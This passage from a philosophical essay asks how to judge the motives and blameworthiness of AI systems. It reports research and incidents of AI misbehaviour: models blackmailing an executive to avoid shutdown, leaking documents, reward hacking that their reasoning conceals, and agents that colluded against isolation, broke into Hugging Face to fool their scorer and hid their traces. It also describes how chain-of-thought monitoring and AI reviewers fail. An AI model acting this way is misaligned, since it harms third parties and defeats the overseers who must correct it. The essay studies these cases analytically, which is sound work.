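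Fleig-Goldstein thinks that some language models already have a limited commitment to norms of rationality. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which kept to the right answer when a user told it that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas the earlier GPT-3 would often agree and apologise. By contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when a user asked for a room without one, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another elephant, which shows how little they could adjust.

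He then sorts failures by the constraints that cause them:

| Constraint that caused the failure | Status of the failure | Example of a driver who misses a change in the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Wrong but not blameworthy | Another car was overtaking dangerously |
| Forgivable | Wrong and blameworthy | The driver was upset about work |
| Competence-undermining | Wrong, but the agent is not accountable | The driver was drunk, and is caught drunk twice more |

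The first row corresponds to an excuse and the last to an exemption. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the classification depends mainly on whether the agent could reasonably be expected to improve. AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways, so people will have to decide anew which row each failure belongs in.

He answers the objection that this only tests robustness by saying that some changes, such as a greater temptation, test a commitment, while others, such as the colour of the sofa the agent is sitting on, don't matter. He accepts that a toaster that went out to get bread when it ran out would be committed to making toast, but says this commitment would be too weak to make it responsible. He responds to the objection that agents must also own up to their failures by saying that an apology is worth little without the ability to recognise and correct the mistake.

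We could apply this test to the payments agent by having a manager falsely tell it that the desperate firm can wait, while the firm's message is still in the prompt. If the agent checked the message and returned the money, that would be some evidence of a commitment. A single success wouldn't be enough, because the agent might have a fixed habit of returning money. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's arithmetic. Evidence of meta-reflection has to show that the system changed its approach because its situation had become harder.

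We can run the proposed test without first identifying the mechanism, but the result doesn't show why the system pursues the goal. Fleig-Goldstein grants that a system might be committed to recycling only to deceive people. An agent might likewise be committed to returning money without giving the owners' interests any weight, so passing the test wouldn't show that the agent has any regard for them.

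The proposal is also awkward when applied to people, because Fleig-Goldstein interprets a persistent failure to adjust as a lack of capacity. On his view, no competent agent is beyond reform. If nothing could make the indifferent Potter care about George, Potter would be incompetent and George couldn't fittingly blame him. Anyone who thinks Potter is blameworthy has a reason to reject the proposal as a general theory of responsibility, even if it remains useful for deciding which machines to rely on.

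### Which obstacles better systems could remove

Sensitivity to wording and the gap between judgement and action are problems with particular systems, and later systems may not have them. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations of the instability they found. A model may have an underlying policy that its wording-sensitive behaviour expresses imperfectly, or it may have no policy beyond that behaviour. In the second case, they think, training a model's outputs would not be enough, and developers would have to rely on restricting how people use it. Researchers could compare these explanations by training a model to ignore wording in some situations and testing it in quite different ones. An improvement that carried over would favour the first explanation.

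Developers could also train a model specifically to pass these tests, which would make a good result less informative. Libert and colleagues warn that their own scores might reward rigid rules over sensitivity to context. Experimenters would therefore need to withhold some test situations from developers.

The problem of identifying the mechanism arises for any system that people can copy, re-instruct and run with different settings. A system with lasting memory and instructions that nobody could rewrite would be easier to treat as one continuing agent, so some artificial systems might largely avoid the problem. A version of it arises for humans too, since nobody has a clear rule for deciding whether terror gives the agoraphobic Fred a new mechanism.

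Whether Keshet's objection applies to every artificial system depends on what he thinks is missing. If words get their meaning from perceiving and acting in the world, a robot that learned them that way might meet his condition. But if a system could do all that while its states meant nothing *to it*, no test of behaviour could show whether any machine met the condition, however well it responded to reasons.

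## Blaming an AI system whose motives are hidden

Model A, the payments agent that did best in the invented test, usually returned misdirected money when the other firm would otherwise go bankrupt. Suppose one day it holds another firm's $8,000 until the end of the month, and that firm goes bankrupt. The test showed that Model A generally responds to this kind of reason, but we can't learn from it why the model failed to respond that day. It may have given the firm's ruin too little weight. It may also have confused two messages, taken the situation for a test, or produced an unlikely phrase early on that led it to the wrong decision.

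Hidden motives cause more trouble for some theories of blame than for others. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether an agent's way of deliberating responds to reasons, which we can test over many cases. Talbert ties blame to disregard, and whether an act shows disregard depends on the agent's reason for it. As with Potter, we can infer from the choice alone only an upper limit on the weight the agent gave the other party.

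We often can't see people's motives either, but we can ask people about them, and we know roughly from our own experience what tempts people. We may have neither advantage with an AI system. A motive is *opaque* if neither the agent's behaviour nor what it says about itself reliably reveals the motive.

Experimenters can partly make up for this by rerunning the model. Suppose Model A holds the money in 12 runs out of 100, but in only 2 out of 100 when we delete the instruction to keep the cash balance high. If deleting the instruction never makes the model hold money it would otherwise have returned, the instruction made the difference in 10 of the 12 runs. There is then about an 83 per cent chance that it did so in the run that ruined the firm. We could rarely be so precise about Potter. But we still don't know whether the model weighed the firm's ruin against the instruction or never took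 the ruin into account.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if its steps match the process that produced the answer. We would learn a good deal about a model's motives from a faithful chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did 25 per cent of the time and R1's did 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings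 where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

These figures show that a model's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that it didn't use the hint. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that Claude relied on a hint, and then find that its reasoning doesn't mention it. If Claude mentions hints 25 per cent of the time when it relies on them and never otherwise, the chance that it relied on this one falls only to about 43 per cent. Similarly, if an agent's reasoning contains no sign of a bad motive, that is only slight evidence that the agent had none.

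*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without any hints, so hints aren't the only cause. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that contradict each other and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were faithful more often than others, but not always.

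*Lie to Me* (2026) surveys earlier research and reports that the faithfulness of a chain of thought depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Some of that research separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is roughly how well an observer can use the reasoning to keep watch on the model. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors, and model families differ sharply in how often this happens. Monitorability may matter more than faithfulness for judging motives. If Potter truthfully told George that he had wanted to teach Billy to be careful, but left out that he also wanted the Baileys ruined, George would know one of Potter's real motives but not the one that matters most for blame.

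### Calling an act unethical and doing it

The evidence looks much stronger when a model's reasoning does contain a damaging admission. In the blackmail experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known version, the model handles email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then blackmailed the executive anyway.

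In a person, this would be knowing wrongdoing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a description of these experiments that attributes the harmful acts to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion or error. But a model might produce the same output because it was trained on many stories about cornered machines and is continuing another one. On Keshet's view, the word "unethical" would mean nothing to the model, so it couldn't have believed that the act was wrong.

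We might try to settle this by deleting the sentence about ethics from the model's reasoning and letting it continue from there. Researchers already study faithfulness by cutting a chain of thought short or inserting mistakes into it. But even if the deletion made no difference to the blackmail, the sentence could still have expressed a real belief. The indifferent Potter really believes that theft is wrong, though this makes no difference to whether he keeps the money. A better test would look for other effects that such a belief usually has. A model that believed blackmail was wrong might choose a harmless alternative when it had one, even if that served its goal less well, or warn others against blackmail.

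The experiment wasn't designed to detect such effects. The researchers deliberately left the models few ways to achieve their goals without doing harm, so we can learn little from the results about what Antill calls avoidance commitments. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This large difference is a reason not to dismiss what the model writes as noise, though it doesn't show that the model's remarks about ethics are related to its behaviour in the same way.

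If we decide that the models knowingly did wrong, we should also ask whether they had an excuse. A person who blackmails someone to avoid being killed acts under duress, and we would blame him less than someone who did it for money. It would be inconsistent to take a model's moral beliefs at face value and ignore the threat to shut it down. Anyone who thinks being shut down isn't bad for a model needs to explain why it can have beliefs about right and wrong but can't be harmed by shutdown. Duress wouldn't excuse the models in every case, because some leaked confidential documents when their goals conflicted with the company's and nobody had threatened to replace them.

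### What METR inferred about OpenAI's agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already classifies incidents involving AI agents partly by the agent's state of mind. Its *June 2026 progress report* rates them by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the scope its user intended, and by what it did to avoid detection. The following month, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The incident has given investigators much more evidence to examine.

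METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents did it. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They describe the agents in ordinary psychological terms such as "believed" and "realized", and so assume part of what philosophers like Keshet dispute.

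METR concluded that the agents' main aim was not to steal the answers to their tasks but to learn how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. METR understands that OpenAI's version made no such check. A summary by the investigator from Redwood (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that learning how to fool the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning. Some gave other reasons, such as looking for solutions to particular tasks.

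METR also found that the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined". They joined because they thought the group's research would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". If we take this at face value, they knowingly did wrong. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, and one described doing so as altruistic in its reasoning. Another called off a similar experiment because it estimated that the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20 per cent and that the result would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. These agents seem to have given some weight to other agents' success, but an agent can care about its accomplices and still disregard the victim.

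Some explanations of the agents' behaviour don't involve any attitude to Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises in its report, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put in more reasoning effort. Such persistence might have led them into Hugging Face's systems without their ever comparing its interests with their own. On Björnsson's account of regard as responsiveness, this would still be a failure of regard if they had the relevant information and it didn't guide them. On Talbert's account, we would need to find at least an implicit judgement that the company's objections didn't matter.

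The agents' secrecy, which FitzPatrick might count as evidence that they knew they were doing wrong, is also ambiguous. They worked hard to disguise the record of what they had done, but METR found that the reasons they wrote down were always about fooling the automated scorer, never people. They also described the plan openly in their chains of thought, even though a scorer with full access could have read those too. METR suggests they may have been open there because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. If so, a developer who started to penalise such admissions might get models that write fewer of them and cheat just as much.

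To estimate how much weight the agents gave Hugging Face's interests, we would want to know what they would have given up to spare it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation* at the forum LessWrong pointed to a passage about one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out, and noted that the agent that found the first way in later vetoed a plan to deceive people. So some of the agents seem to have had limits. But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced their behaviour. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test it in other circumstances.

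They had so much material that they used other AI models to read most of it, including one that had played a small part in the attack. According to the same forum discussion, METR noted that one of these models failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and that a second model, asked to check, suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR found no evidence that either model did this on purpose. Still, anyone trying to infer motives from this much text has to judge the reliability of the AI that reads it as well as the AI that wrote it.

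The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine which "motives" led to misbehaviour and how training produced them. The quotation marks are reasonable. The findings would be very useful for preventing another attack even if the agents turned out to have no motives in the sense that matters for resentment.

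### When the request has a legitimate purpose

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the apparent purpose of an act can affect what a model learns from it. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw that nobody mentions. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

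They also trained a copy of the model on the same flawed code, but this time the user said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The bad behaviour hardly spread. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the request implied about why someone would write it.

Later studies support both parts of this result. A version of the paper in *Nature* (2026) reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same kind of spread after training models on bad medical advice, so the effect isn't limited to code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly elsewhere. When the training instructions said that this cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but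 bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The security class is closer to a justification than to an excuse, because supplying insecure code to a teacher who asks for it isn't wrong in the first place. A better parallel to an excuse would be insecure code by a programmer who was trying to write something safe and made honest mistakes. If training on such mistakes also failed to spread bad behaviour, that would suggest more strongly that models are sensitive to the difference between harm that comes from a bad will and harm that doesn't.

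The experiment shares something with Scanlon's distinction between what an act is and what it means. The same code can be a betrayal of the user or a teaching aid, and people would draw different conclusions about its author in each case. Harmful code that nobody asked for is what a malicious character would produce, so training a model on it may similarly make the model more likely to write as such a character would on any topic. Researchers at OpenAI found some support for this in 2025, when they identified a pattern inside GPT-4o that was associated with "toxic" characters and became more active after this kind of training.

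This evidence is about a model's dispositions and doesn't show what moved it on a particular occasion. Similarly, learning that Potter cheats at cards and lies to his tenants makes it more likely that he took the $8,000 out of disregard, but he could still have taken it by mistake. The dispositions in these experiments also come from training examples that researchers chose, which matters to anyone who thinks, with Fischer and Ravizza, that agents must make their way of deliberating their own to be morally responsible.

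### A measure that leaves intentions out

If motives are so hard to establish, perhaps we should measure blameworthiness without them. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) measure how blameworthy an agent is for a particular outcome by comparing what the agent did with what else it could have done. The measure depends on how much more likely the act made the outcome and how much more burdensome the alternative would have been.

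Call the act *a*, the alternative *b* and the bad outcome *φ*. Let *δ* be the probability of *φ* if the agent does *a*, minus its probability if the agent does *b*, or 0 if that is negative. Let *k* be the extra cost of *b* compared with *a*, or 0 if *b* is no more costly. Then the degree of blameworthiness for *φ*, relative to *b*, is

*δ* × (*N* − *k*) / *N*.

The person making the judgement chooses *N*, a number larger than the cost of any option. The larger *N* is, the less an alternative's cost counts in the agent's favour. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative.

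Suppose Model A holds the money, which gives the other firm a 0.9 chance of bankruptcy. It could instead return the money at once or ask a manager what to do. The costs below are invented, and holding the money costs nothing.

| Alternative | Chance of bankruptcy | *δ* | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if *N* = 100 | Blameworthiness if *N* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the money at once | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
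| Ask a manager | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

If *N* is 100, Model A's degree of blameworthiness for the bankruptcy is 0.64, because it could have returned the money. If *N* is 25, costs carry much more weight. Returning the money would then be too much to ask of the model, but it could easily have asked a manager, so its degree of blameworthiness is 0.48.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the cost term to explain why we don't normally blame a man for refusing to die to save someone else. They also show why blameworthiness has to be measured for a particular outcome. In a variant of the trolley problem, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever won't save five of them, but it will reduce the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no cost, an agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth person's death and 0 for the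 other five.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes use the probabilities an agent should have had instead of the agent's own, as when a drunk driver sincerely thinks he is unlikely to hit anyone, or a lazy doctor hasn't read the warning about a drug. This makes their account easier to apply to AI systems, since we needn't find out what a model believed. But we do have to decide what it *should* have believed, and it isn't obvious whether to compare it with a careful employee or with a better model.

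The measure gives the indifferent, the convinced and the reluctant Potter the same figure, provided that returning the money would cost them the same, because all three knew what would happen to George. The mistaken Potter's figure is 0 if we use his reasonable beliefs, because he thought the money was his own and didn't think keeping it could hurt anyone. These verdicts are close to Johansson Werkmäster's, but the formula doesn't share her requirement that the act be wrong, so someone who pulls a lever that kills one person to save five can be fully blameworthy for the one death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use "blameworthy" for one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention, so the word means less here than it does for Talbert or Wallace.

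Hidden motives are still a problem under their definition of intention, because we have to know what a model prefers to apply it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have done the act had the act made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would have planted it even if it couldn't have hurt her, so he intends Rufus's death but not hers.

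Preferences also affect the measure of blameworthiness itself, because it uses the costs the agent assigns. Suppose, leaving the manager aside, that Model A cares so much about the cash balance that it assigns returning the money a cost of 90 instead of 20. With *N* at 100, its degree of blameworthiness drops from 0.64 to 0.08. On this measure, a miser could become less blameworthy for keeping George's money by loving money more. The natural fix is to use the costs the agent *ought* to have assigned, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already do with probabilities, but then we must again ask how much weight people are owed.

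The measure also gives odd results for large groups, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates. Suppose that 700 agents together have a 0.99 chance of breaking in, and that one agent's withdrawal would lower it to 0.989. Each agent is then blameworthy to degree 0.001 for the break-in. The figures for all 700 add up to only 0.7, while the group as a whole, which could have stayed out, is blameworthy to degree 0.99. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result disconcerting in their example of fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. They suggest looking at the group's blameworthiness as well as each member's, but leave open how to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

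### Blame for agents that may not be blameworthy

So far the aim has been to find out whether an AI system is blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that it can make sense to blame one even if it isn't. They need only a minimal kind of agent, with something like beliefs and goals on which it acts. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Blaming people has several valuable functions.
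2. If blame would still serve enough of these functions when we direct it at another kind of agent, we have some reason to extend it to that kind of agent.
3. Blame would serve enough of them when we direct it at AI systems.
4. So we have some reason to blame AI systems.

By "some reason" they mean one that other considerations can outweigh. They don't count making the guilty suffer among the valuable functions of blame, and they doubt that blame could make an AI system suffer anyway. They also don't claim that we can have a proper moral conversation with present systems, which can't explain how they reached their decisions. The evidence on chains of thought mostly supports them about this inability.

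Their argument rests on functions of blame that depend more on the people doing the blaming. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest that their safety matters, show one another that they care about the norm, and start a discussion about how cars should behave. We still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, although they can't answer or reform. Blame can also help us manage our relations with a system, as when a household stops trusting an AI butler that neglects the staff rota.

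Blame might change the system too, if developers built it to learn from people's reproaches. Altehenger and Menges suggest that this could work better than with humans, because weakness of will wouldn't stop the system from acting on what it had learned. That now looks too optimistic, because models often judge one way and act another, and Betley's experiment shows that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody had considered.

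Blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is usually unfair because it hurts them. Altehenger and Menges think this objection doesn't apply to AI systems if blame doesn't harm them. But blame can be mistaken even when it isn't unfair. On Hieronymi's account, resenting the car would be a mistake if it had no attitude to pedestrians, however much good the resentment did. Altehenger and Menges can accept this. They distinguish blame that makes sense from blame that is *fully* appropriate, which must also be fitting and deserved, and they claim only that blaming AI systems that aren't blameworthy makes sense. So their argument gives us a reason to act and speak in certain ways, but doesn't affect the second step of the two-step argument.

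I also doubt that the functions explain why the target has to be an agent. If I angrily denounce a badly designed junction where drivers keep hitting cyclists, I can signal my values, show solidarity with the injured and start a useful conversation. Yet it would be odd to say that I have a reason to blame the junction rather than the council that built it. Managing relationships seems to require something that can meet or fail to meet our expectations, so that function may give Altehenger and Menges a better case. But we can stop relying on an AI butler without blaming it, just as we can stop using an unreliable car.

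Blaming the system may also distract us from the people who made it. Altehenger and Menges think this is a serious worry and give three replies. First, the worry may outweigh the reason for blaming the system, but they never meant that reason to be decisive. Second, in some cases no person is blameworthy, so blaming the system lets nobody off. Third, a victim sometimes needs immediate support when only the machine is there to respond to. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a bystander might reasonably object at once, without waiting to find out who programmed it. The third reply is plausible, but the bystander could show the same solidarity by saying that the treatment is unacceptable, without blaming the robot.

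### Blame for developers and users

Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when an AI system causes unjustified harm and nobody is blameworthy for it. The system may not be the right kind of agent to blame, and the people involved may not have been able to foresee or control what it did.

Ordinary people don't seem to leave such a gap when they divide blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much each party was to blame when an AI system made money for its user by hacking bank accounts.

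| What happens | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the system to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money, and the system decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the system more when it chose the means, but they still gave a user who had asked only for money a blame rating of about 50. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a human who received the vague instruction and decided to hack was rated about 94, compared with 74 for the AI system that had done the same. So people seem to hold AI systems to account for their choices, but less than they would a person. When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the loss. They then attributed less to the user, but hardly changed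 their judgements of the AI system.

Blame also depended on how the story described the machine. In one study, Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The way a company describes its product could therefore influence how people assign blame. These reactions to short fictional stories can't show who deserves the blame.

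We can ask the same questions about the people involved that the two-step argument raises about Potter. In one of the stories, the developer found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. We can see that this developer may have given the banks' customers too little weight without deciding whether the system has motives. The people in charge may hide their reasons too, but investigators can question them and read their emails. Investigators also know far more about why people cut corners than about why a model does.

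If the developer tested the system carefully and nobody could have foreseen the attack, there may be no one to blame. This doesn't always mean that our moral concepts are flawed, since nobody was to blame when Beth tripped and splashed a passer-by. The victims of an AI system still need compensation, but they don't have to wait for a finding of disregard to get it. Altehenger and Menges cite Christian List's proposal to back such systems with assets or insurance to pay for the harm they cause.
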